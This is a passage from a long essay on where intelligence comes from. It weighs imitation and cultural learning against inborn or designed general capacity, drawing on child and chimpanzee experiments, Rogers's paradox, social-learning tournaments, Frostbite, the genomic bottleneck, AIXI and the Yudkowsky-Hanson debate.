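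The psychologist Cecilia Heyes disagrees, arguing in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that people also acquire the means of social learning from others, including imitation, language and the ability to understand what others are thinking. She thinks a human baby is born with a friendlier temperament than a young chimpanzee, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and a more powerful version of the general-purpose learning that other animals have. To imitate a raised eyebrow, the baby has to connect the sight of someone else's eyebrow with the feeling of moving its own, which it can't see. Heyes thinks it learns this connection mainly because adults constantly imitate babies, with some help from mirrors and from games in which everyone does the same thing at once.

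If she's right, newborns shouldn't be able to imitate. Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported in 1977 that babies two to three weeks old stuck out their tongues after an adult did. But when Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) followed 106 babies through their first nine weeks, they found no reliable imitation of any gesture they tried. The babies stuck out their tongues about as often when the adult did something else. Meltzoff and others reanalysed the data and said the babies did imitate tongue movements. Jacqueline Davis and colleagues (2021) then combined 336 results from many studies and found imitation on average. But of the 13 possible reasons they tested for why the studies differed, only the research group that had done the work mattered, which is a reason to doubt the average.

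A similar dispute concerns how people choose whom to copy. Researchers have described at least 26 strategies, such as copying the majority or copying successful people, and models of cultural evolution usually treat them as separate, specialised rules. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* argues that one general mechanism of learning from reward can explain important parts of this list. Someone who benefited from copying a successful neighbour, for example, would do it more often. If this is right, people partly learn how to copy by trial and error. Scott-Phillips (2022), in *Biological adaptations for culture*, also doubts that such rules are inborn. He points out that people can be prone to imitate without having evolved to do so, and attributes more to flexible human communication.

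If Tomasello is right, engineers may need to build in some ability to join in with others before a machine can learn much from them. If Heyes is right, a powerful general learner could acquire that ability by interacting with suitable partners.

### Sutton's claim about children

Sutton thinks imitation matters far less than these authors suppose. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he said that he sees children trying things out, and that nature doesn't supply animals with examples of the correct action. When Patel brought up Henrich's work, Sutton replied that cultural learning was a small thing on top of basic trial and error and learning to predict.

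A child who watches someone tie a shoelace sees the fingers move but not the commands the brain sends to the muscles, so the child still has to practise. Imitation is easier for a language model because the text it copies consists of the same tokens it has to produce.

But experiments show that children do copy, and sometimes more than they need to. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and children aged three and four how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstrator pushed a stick into a hole in the top, then used it to fetch the reward through a hole in the front. The first step did nothing, because a barrier separated the top hole from the reward. With an opaque box, which hid the barrier, the chimpanzees and the children copied both steps. With a transparent box, the chimpanzees mostly skipped the useless step, but the children still copied it.

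Researchers call this overimitation. When Derek Lyons and colleagues (2007) told children to leave out unnecessary actions, the children still copied them. Zanna Clay and Claudio Tennie (2018) made pointless hand movements over a box before opening it, and none of the 46 bonobos they tested copied the movements, though many of the children they tested did. Overimitation is a sensible habit for anyone who will have to learn a recipe like the one for manioc, even though it makes children look less intelligent than apes. Richard Berl and Barry Hewlett (2015) found little of it in young children of the Aka, a foraging people of the Congo Basin, so upbringing probably plays a part.

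Copying also gives children solutions that they rarely find alone. Sarah Beck and colleagues (2011) asked children to lift a small bucket out of a tall tube and gave them a pipe cleaner. Children aged three to five consistently failed to think of bending it into a hook, but even the youngest could easily make one after a demonstration. Chimpanzees can also learn skills from others that they don't discover themselves. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) left a puzzle box with two groups totalling 66 chimpanzees for three months, and none worked out how to use it. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the skill.

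These results make it hard to argue that imitation plays almost no part in learning, at least from about the age of three. Sutton may still be right about infancy, because learning to grasp, crawl and babble takes an enormous amount of practice and nobody has shown that imitation contributes much to learning these skills.

### The arithmetic of copying

Copying looks like a bargain because it saves the cost of finding things out. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, showed that it might not make a population any better off. He imagined a species called the snerdwump, some of whose members try things for themselves while others copy a random member of the previous generation. Suppose that:

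- the right behaviour is worth 1, and one that is out of date is worth 0 on average;
- trying always finds the right behaviour but costs 0.2, so it pays 0.8;
- copying is free;
- the environment changes with probability 0.1 per generation.

Let $p$ be the share of the population that copies, and $x$ the chance that a copier ends up with an up-to-date behaviour. For this to happen, the environment must have stayed the same, which has a probability of 0.9. The snerdwump it copied must also have been right, either because it had tried for itself (probability $1-p$) or because it was a copier with an up-to-date behaviour (probability $px$). So

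$$x = 0.9\,[(1-p) + px], \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad x = \frac{0.9\,(1-p)}{1-0.9p}.$$

When copiers are very rare, $x$ is close to 0.9. They do better than the snerdwumps that try for themselves, leave more offspring, and become more common. As $p$ approaches 1, hardly anyone is keeping track of the environment and $x$ falls toward 0. The population settles where both ways of learning pay the same, at $x = 0.8$:

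$$0.8\,(1-0.9p) = 0.9\,(1-p) \;\Rightarrow\; 0.18p = 0.1 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.556.$$

About 56% of the snerdwumps now copy, but the average payoff is still 0.8, as it was before copying existed. This is called Rogers's paradox. Each new copier gained by avoiding trial and error, but also made the information that other copiers relied on a little older.

Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, proposed a solution. A critical learner copies first, checks whether the copied behaviour works, and tries for itself only if it doesn't. Suppose the whole population does this and each change in the environment makes the old behaviour wrong. Everyone ends each generation with the right behaviour, so a copy fails only if the environment has changed since, which happens a tenth of the time. The average payoff is

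$$1 - 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.98.$$

This assumes that checking doesn't reduce fitness and always gives the right answer. If checking reduced fitness by more than 0.18, critical learners would do worse than a population that never copied. Enquist and colleagues also considered cases where trying sometimes fails and copying is sometimes inaccurate. They found that critical learning still competes well with the alternatives, unless copying is very inaccurate or reduces fitness much more than trying does, or the environment changes very often.

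There are two reasons to be careful about applying these numbers to people. First, people depend most on what others tell them when they can't easily check it themselves. A cook, for example, can't find out in an afternoon whether her manioc is slowly poisoning anyone. Second, the model leaves out the ratchet. A snerdwump can always find the right behaviour by itself at a penalty of 0.2, so copying can only spare it that penalty, whereas Henrich and Tomasello are mostly interested in knowledge that nobody could find alone, however hard they tried.

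### A tournament of strategies

*Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, Boyd and colleagues, 2010) compared many more ways of learning by holding a competition. Entrants wrote rules for agents in a simulated world with 100 possible behaviours. A few behaviours had high payoffs, most had low ones, and the payoffs changed over time. In each round an agent made one of three moves. INNOVATE taught it a random new behaviour. OBSERVE showed it what another agent was doing, with some errors. EXPLOIT earned it the payoff of a behaviour it already knew. Learning earned nothing, so an agent that spent too long on it fell behind. Agents that earned more left more offspring, and an entry scored well if its agents came to make up a large share of the population.

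The competition drew 104 entries. The winner, *discountmachine*, learned almost entirely by copying and gave less weight to older information, although most theories had predicted that a mixture of copying and innovating would win. Kevin Laland, one of the organisers, told Science News that social learning "annihilates" learning alone. *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge* (Rendell, Boyd and colleagues, 2011) reports that the best entries relied on copying even when the environment changed fast.

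Copying did well because agents mostly used the best behaviour they knew. Observers therefore saw mostly good behaviours, while INNOVATE picked at random from the whole list. Human text gives a language model a similar advantage, since people are more likely to write down what worked than what failed.

The problem that Rogers described remained, though. When the organisers ran populations of a single entry, those that had ranked highest in the competition tended to earn less than those that innovated more. The entries that relied on copying had won partly at the expense of competitors that were still innovating.

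This tournament had no ratchet either, so Miu, Rendell and colleagues (2024), in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, ran another with 51 entries and a fourth move. REFINE improved a behaviour the agent already knew, and any agent that copied the behaviour got the improvement too. After about ten refinements, even a poor behaviour gave a higher reward than the best unrefined one. Copying was still the most efficient way to learn, and refining generally didn't benefit the agent that did it, because it lost time while others could copy the result. Agents that refined only in certain conditions did best while the population's behaviours were improving. Once the behaviours were highly refined, simple copiers did best. Miu and colleagues think this could partly explain why cumulative culture is so rare in nature. Designers of populations of artificial agents might be able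 to avoid the problem by rewarding agents that make improvements.

### Other agents as a source of new data

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues apply this tradition to AI. Like Silver and Sutton, they think that copying human data can't take a system much beyond what the data contain. Their example is the double-slit experiment, which eventually led to quantum physics. A system trained on everything people knew before the experiment would have had no way to predict the result. They argue that the bottleneck is the move from absorbing data to generating new data.

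Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues disagree with Silver and Sutton about whether one agent can generate enough new experience. In a small, unchanging world, an agent finds a good way to behave and then repeats it, so it stops seeing anything new. Rewarding curiosity helps, but somebody still has to decide which direction is worth exploring. Other agents can remove this difficulty because, as they learn, they change the world for everyone else, and behaviour that used to work stops working. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues hope for "compounding innovation", in which each new behaviour creates the opportunity for the next.

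They look to biology for three social sources of new data:

- **Living in groups.** Competition for food pushes some animals to use what others have overlooked. It also produces arms races: faster cheetahs favour faster prey, which favour still faster cheetahs.
- **Relationships.** Once animals recognise each other, they can return favours, form alliances, cheat and learn to detect cheating. They can also learn skills from one another.
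- **Major evolutionary transitions.** Sometimes separate units combine into a larger one, as cells did when they formed bodies. Human language may have started another such transition, because it allows groups to pass on knowledge and to organise their members through norms and institutions.

The paper describes how each of these mechanisms can stall. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, strong players settle on a small set of strategies and have little left to discover. Imitation can reduce innovation when innovating takes a lot of effort or resources, much as in Rogers's model. When units combine, the members often become simpler, and in some social insects, specialised workers have smaller brains. The authors think a system with all of these mechanisms would be more likely to succeed, but acknowledge that existing multi-agent systems haven't achieved compounding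 innovation.

This is a reasonable research programme, but most of the evidence for it comes from the history of life. That evidence shows that these social processes accompanied the growth of human intelligence, but can't show that they would be enough to produce it in machines. Human ancestors also had large brains, hands and bodies to keep alive.

### Intelligence in the plural

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect intelligence to grow through billions of people interacting with even more AI agents, and think the idea of a single superintelligent mind is almost certainly wrong. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds, including language, writing, law and bureaucracy. In their example, a Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy, and the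 accounting system was in effect more intelligent than he was. They see the same pattern within a single model, citing experiments in which its reasoning resembled a discussion among several people.

They conclude that designers should work as hard on institutions for AI agents as on the agents themselves. A court can function no matter who the judge is, because everyone knows what a judge is supposed to do. They think large numbers of agents will need similar roles and rules.

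Some of their history is open to question. They write that primate intelligence grew with group size and not with the difficulty of the habitat, but Alex DeCasien and colleagues (2017) compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. The scribe is also a better example of what institutions can do than of where intelligence comes from. Chimpanzees organized into a grain office couldn't have run an economy, so the members' abilities must matter too.

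Bakshi (2026) argues in *What General Intelligence Requires* that general intelligence requires taking part in cultural transmission. He or she distinguishes this process from its products. A language model trained on court judgments has the products, while judges take part in the process by writing decisions that later judges cite and reinterpret. Drawing on Henrich and Tomasello, Bakshi argues that much of human intelligence lies in this process, and that no system in use by early 2026 took part in it in the relevant sense.

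The conclusion seems too strong. Bakshi admits it's harder to establish than the claim that intelligence requires the products of culture. Humans are the only generally intelligent beings anyone can study, and they all grow up among others, so studying them can't show whether a different kind of mind would need to. Bakshi also defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire skills in any domain with enough time and information, and a system could have that capacity without passing anything on to others.

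### Models as libraries

One can agree with almost everything Henrich says about humans and still deny that copying human culture makes a machine intelligent. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and Evans take roughly this position in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025). They think a language model belongs with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered, and that it is a mistake to treat it as an intelligent agent. Evans's later paper cites this one but describes a model's reasoning as a debate among different perspectives, which is a little hard to reconcile with the earlier view.

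Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik argued in 2023 that asking whether such a model is intelligent is like asking whether a university library is intelligent. Imitation passes on what people already know, but they thought discovery requires an agent that tries to find out what is true and tests its ideas against the world, as young children do.

They tested this with a task about tools. In one version, people and models had to choose the object that went best with another, such as a ruler with a drawing compass. In another version, they had to choose a ruler, a teapot with a round base, or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. People don't usually associate teapots with drawing, but they can trace around the base. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85% of the time and adults about 96%. GPT-4, the best of the models, chose it about 76% of the time, although it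 did nearly as well as the children at saying which objects went together.

Nobody seems to have published the same comparison with models from 2025 or 2026. The gap has probably closed, since GPT-4 was only nine points behind the children and an OpenAI model released a few months earlier had done far worse. The test is also an odd measure of discovery, because choosing the teapot from three objects is much easier than thinking of it. In Beck's experiment, children of a similar age mostly failed when they had to invent the tool themselves. The comparison with a library also fits pretraining better than the later stages, in which a model tries its own answers and learns from the scores. Yiu and her colleagues could reply that this is no longer imitation, which would save their point about imitation but make "library" an incomplete description of the models people now use.

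Machines can sometimes add to human culture as well as pass it on. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, 1,155 people solved puzzles in which they chose ten moves through a network to collect points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points later. People usually missed this strategy because they tend to avoid early losses, but they could learn it from machines and pass it on. The researchers designed the puzzles to give machines this advantage, so the study shows that such transmission can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

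If models mainly pass on what people know, then Rogers's arithmetic applies to the people who use them. Le analyses what happens when people can ask a model instead of finding things out themselves, and the model learns from what people write. Each person who asks saves some effort but adds nothing new for the model to learn. In the simplest case, with Rogers's numbers, people would keep switching to the model until it was right only 80% of the time. Asking it would then be no better than finding out for themselves, which takes an effort of 0.2. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) examines the same problem in simulated populations. According to Le, those simulations show that people can escape it if they go back to learning for themselves whenever the AI's answer fails, as Enquist's critical learners do. But they would have to notice the failure, which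 is easy with a bad recipe for bread and much harder with one for manioc.

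## The case for a general capacity that is designed or inborn

A dog in a Tukano kitchen can watch the cook every day and gets plenty of scraps as rewards, but it never learns to prepare manioc. Rewards and the chance to watch others do little for a learner that can't use them, so some researchers think the important part of intelligence is what the learner starts with.

Those who argue for a designed or inborn general capacity make two arguments, which people often confuse. The first is that learning only works if the learner starts with a lot of structure suited to its world. The second is that intelligence is a single, fairly compact capacity that an engineer could find and build.

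### What babies start with

Every learner needs some structure, because data alone never settle a question. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter give an example in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula

$$2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$$

also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when $k$ is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it continues with 58. Anyone who answers 10 already prefers simple rules to complicated ones.

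The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke thinks babies start with much more than a preference for simplicity. In *What Babies Know* (2022) she describes six systems of "core knowledge", which deal with objects, places, numbers, shapes, agents and social partners. The system for objects represents them as solid things that hold together and continue to exist when hidden.

Babies can't answer questions, so researchers measure how long they look at things. Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman (1985) showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge, until the babies lost interest. They then put a box in the screen's path. Sometimes the screen stopped at the box, and sometimes it swung all the way, as if the box had vanished. The babies looked longer at the full swing, which suggests that they expected the hidden box to stop the screen. Susan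 Rivera and colleagues (1999) found a simpler explanation, that babies prefer to look at the larger movement even when there is no box.

By five months, infants have also had time to learn a good deal about objects such as boxes. Tests on newborns have given mixed results. Véronique Izard and colleagues (2009) found that babies a few days old who heard groups of 4 or 12 sounds looked longer at pictures with the same number of objects. But Alan Slater and colleagues (1990) found that newborns, unlike four-month-olds, don't treat the two visible ends of a rod moving behind a block as one object. Experiments on chicks provide cleaner evidence, because researchers can control everything the chicks see. Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara (2011) raised chicks that had never seen one thing hide another. When the object they had imprinted on disappeared, the chicks searched behind a screen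 that was big enough to hide it.

Engineers have trained networks with and without such knowledge built in. Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) gave a network a built-in way to track separate objects. After as little as 28 hours of video, its predictions were less accurate when it was shown something physically impossible, a rough equivalent of surprise. Similar networks without object tracking did much worse. But Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a network without built-in object tracking to predict hidden parts of ordinary videos. On one standard test, it distinguished possible events from impossible ones 98% of the time, and a version trained on only a week of video did better than chance.

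So a machine can learn about objects by watching video, but a week of video is more experience than a newly hatched chick has. Networks that predicted individual pixels performed close to chance. The network that succeeded predicted a more abstract summary of the scene, a goal that people had chosen for it.

### Frostbite

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, argue that machines need something like the knowledge babies have to learn as people do. They call it "start-up software" and emphasise two parts of it: an intuitive physics of objects and an intuitive psychology of what others want. They claim that a child has both early and uses them to learn everything else, but they don't insist that either is inborn.

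Their main example is *Frostbite*, an Atari game from 1983. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes while avoiding bears and geese, and has to get inside before time runs out. DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent, DQN, reached human level or better on 29 of 49 games but did badly at *Frostbite*. After about 924 hours of game time, it scored less than 10% of what a professional player scored after two hours. Later versions did better, and one reached 96% of the professional's score, but they also needed a lot of practice. Another, which eventually reached 83%, was still below 3.5% after two hours, compared with about 1.5% for random play.

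Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then tried the game. Within 20 minutes of practice, both had beaten the professional's average of 4,335 points, with best scores of 7,810 and 6,710.

Lake and colleagues also point out that a person who knows the game can immediately play for a different goal, such as losing as fast as possible or beating a friend by only a little to avoid embarrassing them. DQN would have needed retraining. Lake and colleagues take this as a sign that people learn a model of how the game works, whereas DQN only learned which buttons had earned points.

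The obvious reply is that the comparison is unfair, because the human players had decades of experience, much of it learned from other people, and had just watched an expert. They already knew what ice and bears were, and that a game has a goal. Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured how much this kind of knowledge helps by changing the pictures in a simple video game so that ladders, enemies and objects no longer looked like what they were. People took about two minutes to finish the original game and more than 20 to finish the altered version.

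Lake and colleagues accept the objection and say it supports their view. They argue that people learn so fast because they never start from scratch, and they're right. But if the knowledge people start with can come from earlier experience, *Frostbite* is evidence that learners need prior knowledge, not that anyone has to design it. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes one way training can supply it. A network that practises on a wide mixture of tasks can acquire a strong inductive bias for new tasks of the same kind.

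Machines have also become faster learners since then. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, passed the human median across 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each, though it still did very badly at *Frostbite*.

### A gigabyte of instructions

Newborn animals have skills they did not learn from others. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, Zador (2019) points out that spiders hunt from birth and that a colt can walk within hours. Two closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and pups of one species raised by mothers of the other dig like their biological parents.

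Zador explains this by competition. If one species is 98% competent at birth and another is 50% competent and needs a month of learning to catch up, more of the first will survive the month. Learning is worth the delay only if it leads to better performance in the end, for instance because the environment changes. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but each individual has to learn where the good ones are.

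He concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, which raises the question of how it fits. A human genome has about $3 \times 10^9$ letters, each worth two bits, so it holds at most $6 \times 10^9$ bits, or a little under a gigabyte. The brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with at least a thousand connections each, which makes $10^{14}$ connections. To say where one of them goes means picking one neuron out of $10^{11}$, which takes $\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37$ bits. A full wiring list would therefore need

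$$37 \times 10^{14} = 3.7 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits},$$

about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. (Zador rounds this up to at least six orders of magnitude.) The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and some 7,000 connections. By the same method its list takes under 60,000 bits, which would fit in its genome thousands of times over, and worms of the same strain do have largely the same wiring.

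The human genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and thinks it may be useful, because rules short enough to pass through it have to be general. The visual and auditory parts of the cortex, for example, have quite similar wiring. Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues (2024) tested the idea by compressing the connections of trained artificial networks by several orders of magnitude and growing new networks from the compressed version. Some of the new networks, without any training of their own, performed nearly as well as the originals.

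A genome of this size can't contain detailed facts about the world, so most of what an adult knows must come from experience. But a gigabyte is still a lot of room for instructions about what to notice and how to learn. Most of Zador's examples combine inborn and learned abilities. Newborn babies, for instance, can tell faces apart, and then learn the particular faces around them.

### Evolution and machine search

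Evolution is a kind of trial and error. Zador describes it as a reinforcement algorithm that runs over generations, with the number of offspring as the reward. In his account, evolution slowly adjusts the rules for wiring the brain, and each animal learns within the brain those rules have built. Training an artificial network from random settings has to accomplish what both processes do, so comparing it with one child's learning is misleading.

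This is a good answer to the claim that inborn structure needs a designer, but it doesn't show that an individual could do without the structure. The amount of search required also looks daunting, since Zador estimates that natural evolution drew on the lives of quadrillions of animals. An engineer who doesn't want to repeat that has to design some of the structure, copy it from brains, or find a faster search.

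DeepMind has tried a faster search for one part of the design, the learning rule. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), agents practised in toy environments while an outer process adjusted their learning rule. The process found its own version of the method that carries a lever's value back to the door. The rule also worked on Atari games that had not been used in the search.

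The larger version worked better. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) represented the rule as a neural network and improved it using the experience of many agents in many complex environments. The rule outperformed all existing human-designed rules on the standard set of Atari games. According to *Paper Notes* (2026), a reader's summary of the study, it also transferred to benchmarks that weren't used to discover it, including the dungeon game *NetHack*, and a second rule discovered in a wider range of environments was stronger still.

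This is the best evidence so far that trial and error can do work that people had assumed needed a designer. Silver co-wrote the paper, so the result also fits his present company's plans. People still chose the environments, the reward, the general form of the rule and the method of searching for it. And an agent that uses the finished rule has it from the start, much as a colt is born with its legs. The result shows that a search can produce this structure in place of a person, but it doesn't challenge Zador's claim that learners need the structure.

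### One child's head camera

Children seem to need help from inborn rules to learn words. When an adult says "ball", the word could refer to the toy, its colour, its roundness or the act of throwing it. Some psychologists therefore think children start with constraints on what words can mean, such as an assumption that different words have different meanings.

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, tested how much a network could learn without such constraints. A child had worn a head camera for a few hours at a time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of this video, about 1% of the child's waking hours, which gave them 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. One network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training made the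 two lists more alike if the frame and the utterance came from the same moment, and less alike if they didn't.

In the test, the model got a word and had to pick the matching picture out of four, so guessing would give 25%.

| Test | This model | A model trained on 400 million captioned web images |
|---|---|---|
| 22 concepts, in frames from the child's own videos | 61.6% | 66.7% |
| 64 concepts, as single objects on a white background | 34.7% | 99.4% |

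When the researchers shuffled the training data so that utterances no longer matched frames, accuracy on the 22 concepts fell to 26.7%. The model had therefore learned from words and things appearing together. It also made understandable mistakes, such as associating "hand" with sand, because adults mostly mentioned the child's hands when the child was playing in sand.

Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input*, repeated the work with three children and 41 concepts. Accuracy ranged from 43% to 51% and was lowest for a child whose parents were often recorded talking about things that weren't in view.

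These results came from very little data, and they weaken the claim that children can't learn their first nouns without special rules for language, but they show little beyond that. The model learned from still frames, which are little help with verbs, and from text already divided into words. It also went through the same recordings many times. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that the model benefited from the child's own behaviour. The child chose where to look, and adults talked about what the child was doing, so the recordings already reflected some of what children bring to word learning. A network that matches "ball" to a ball also doesn't yet have grammar or any understanding of what the speaker wants.

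### Intelligence as one number

Zador doesn't believe in a single general capacity. He writes that what people call artificial general intelligence "is not general at all" and consists of a specialised set of human abilities. So the evidence about babies, colts and genomes can't establish that intelligence is a single capacity.

Legg and Hutter provide the most exact version of the idea. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

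$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action in view of everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay more than 1 in total.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
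- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the weighted sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

If one environment takes 10 bits to describe and another takes 20, their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/1,048,576, so success in the simpler one counts 1,024 times as much. This builds the preference for the answer 10 over 58 into the definition, because an agent that expects simple patterns will usually do well. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it fails everywhere except in one rather complex environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

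The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. At every step it considers all the environments that fit its experience so far, weights them by simplicity, works out every possible future in each, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, because finding $K$ for an environment would require trying every shorter program to see whether it gives the same result. Some of those programs run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones. Even if all the values of $K$ were known, a computer would have far too many futures to check.

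Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, explain that a computer can only approach the measure in the limit, so it is hard to turn into a practical test. They estimate it by testing agents on a sample of random programs. The definition itself has also drawn objections. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the broad range of environments but rejects simplicity as a basis for weighting them. A program's length also depends on the programming language, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that even AIXI can behave very stupidly if the language is badly chosen.

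AIXI matters to the argument about a single capacity because its description is so short. It starts without any facts about the world and would learn whatever its experience allowed, so a compact general learner is at least possible in principle. But AIXI can be this simple only because it has unlimited computing power. A real machine needs shortcuts, and it might need thousands of them, each suited to a different kind of problem. The measure can't rule this out, because an agent's score depends only on what it achieves, not on what is inside it.

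### A few insights or a mass of content

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in late 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought intelligence depended on a small number of deep insights about design, and that a single project that found them might build a system that gathered knowledge for itself, improved its own design and quickly overtook everyone else. Hanson thought a capable mind consists mostly of content, meaning many facts, skills and small tools, and that good designs matter less. He expected many groups to build up this content slowly and trade it, as firms do in an economy.

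Hanson spoke warmly of Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to type common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat had concluded from his earlier programs that machines learned slowly because they knew so little. Cyc has since collected millions of statements without becoming generally intelligent, which counts against entering knowledge by hand.

In 2017, Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his view, because it had used one fairly simple method to surpass everything people had learned about Go. Hanson replied that we can learn little from a single board game about systems that have to do many things.

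Language models give each of them something. The program that trains one is tiny compared with the text it learns from, and the same method absorbs law, cookery and computer code. Nobody had to design a module for each, as Yudkowsky would have hoped. But the models are useless without the text, which is an enormous mass of content that millions of people accumulated, much as Hanson said. On the question of where a system's abilities come from, I would score this slightly in Hanson's favour, were it not that he expected far more of the work to go into

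 separate tools than it has.

Bakshi goes further than Hanson and lists 23 separate constraints on general intelligence, drawn from computing, anthropology, law and economics. Because no constraint reduces to another, Bakshi concludes that no single advance in design could produce general intelligence. This doesn't follow, because one design can meet several independent constraints. A dog walks and swims with the same four legs, for example, although the demands of swimming don't reduce to those of walking.

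### Humans and chimpanzees

The most popular evidence for a compact general capacity comes from human origins. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six or seven million years ago. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's but has the same general layout, and Zador notes that nobody has found a fundamental principle in it that a mouse's brain lacks. Yet human technology has advanced far beyond the stones chimpanzees use to crack nuts, and has taken people to the Moon.

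Yudkowsky and others infer that modest evolutionary changes to an ape's brain pushed a general capacity past a threshold, so that the brain could suddenly reason about almost anything. They argue that whatever lets people do orbital mechanics must be general, because skill at it never helped our ancestors have more children. If a few changes to the brain produced this capacity, engineers might also need only a few to build it.

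Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a different explanation in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or passing on knowledge, because these bring little benefit to an animal that lives like a chimpanzee. Once these abilities became more useful, selection improved them quickly. The jump therefore reflects a change in what evolution was selecting for. AI developers are always trying to improve useful abilities, so Christiano expects AI progress to be smoother.

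Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, put more weight on culture in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). An animal learns an enormous amount during its life, but nearly all of it is lost when the animal dies, because genes pass very little information to the next generation. Culture let humans keep what they had learned and build on it. Pope thinks this was a one-time gain, because developers already train AI systems on the accumulated records.

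A small calculation shows how accumulation can turn a slight difference between individuals into a vast one between species. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and passes on a share $r$ of everything it knows. Its knowledge then levels off at

$$\frac{1}{1-r}.$$

The species ends up with 2 units if $r$ is 0.5, 10 if $r$ is 0.9, and 100 if $r$ is 0.99. Individuals are equally good at discovering things in all three cases.

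The timing fits this account fairly well. People in Morocco had brains of about modern size some 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and spaceflight in the last century. Most of the gap in achievement therefore opened without any known large change in the brain. A defender of the threshold can reply that crossing it made the accumulation possible. That may be true, but the Moon landing would then reflect how much has accumulated since and be only weak evidence of how powerful the original capacity was.

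Intelligent people can also be helpless without the right knowledge. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the local Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers had eaten nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha prepared carefully, and had probably prepared it wrongly. But the first people to settle at Cooper Creek arrived without local knowledge and survived, which chimpanzees have never done in a similar desert.

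Culture can't be the whole explanation. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home, almost like a daughter, and she learned to say about four words. Speech was a harsh test, because chimpanzees have poor control of their voices. From 1966 Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught sign language to another chimpanzee, Washoe, who learned about 130 signs but didn't go on to acquire a human education either. Humans must have some inborn advantage. It could be a better general capacity or, as Tomasello thinks, something narrower that helps them learn from others.

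If the threshold account is right, a human mind that inherited no knowledge from earlier generations should still be far better than a chimpanzee at unfamiliar problems, whereas if accumulation is the main explanation, it should be only somewhat better. Nobody can raise a child that way, but researchers could try something similar with machines by training networks of increasing size without any human records and seeing whether, at some size, performance jumps on many unrelated tasks at once. They could also keep the size fixed and let each generation of networks build on what the last one found. A jump in the first experiment would support the threshold account, and a large, continuing gain in the second would support accumulation. The history of language models can't settle the question, because developers have usually given larger models more human text as well.

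## Whether trial and error adds abilities or sharpens copied ones

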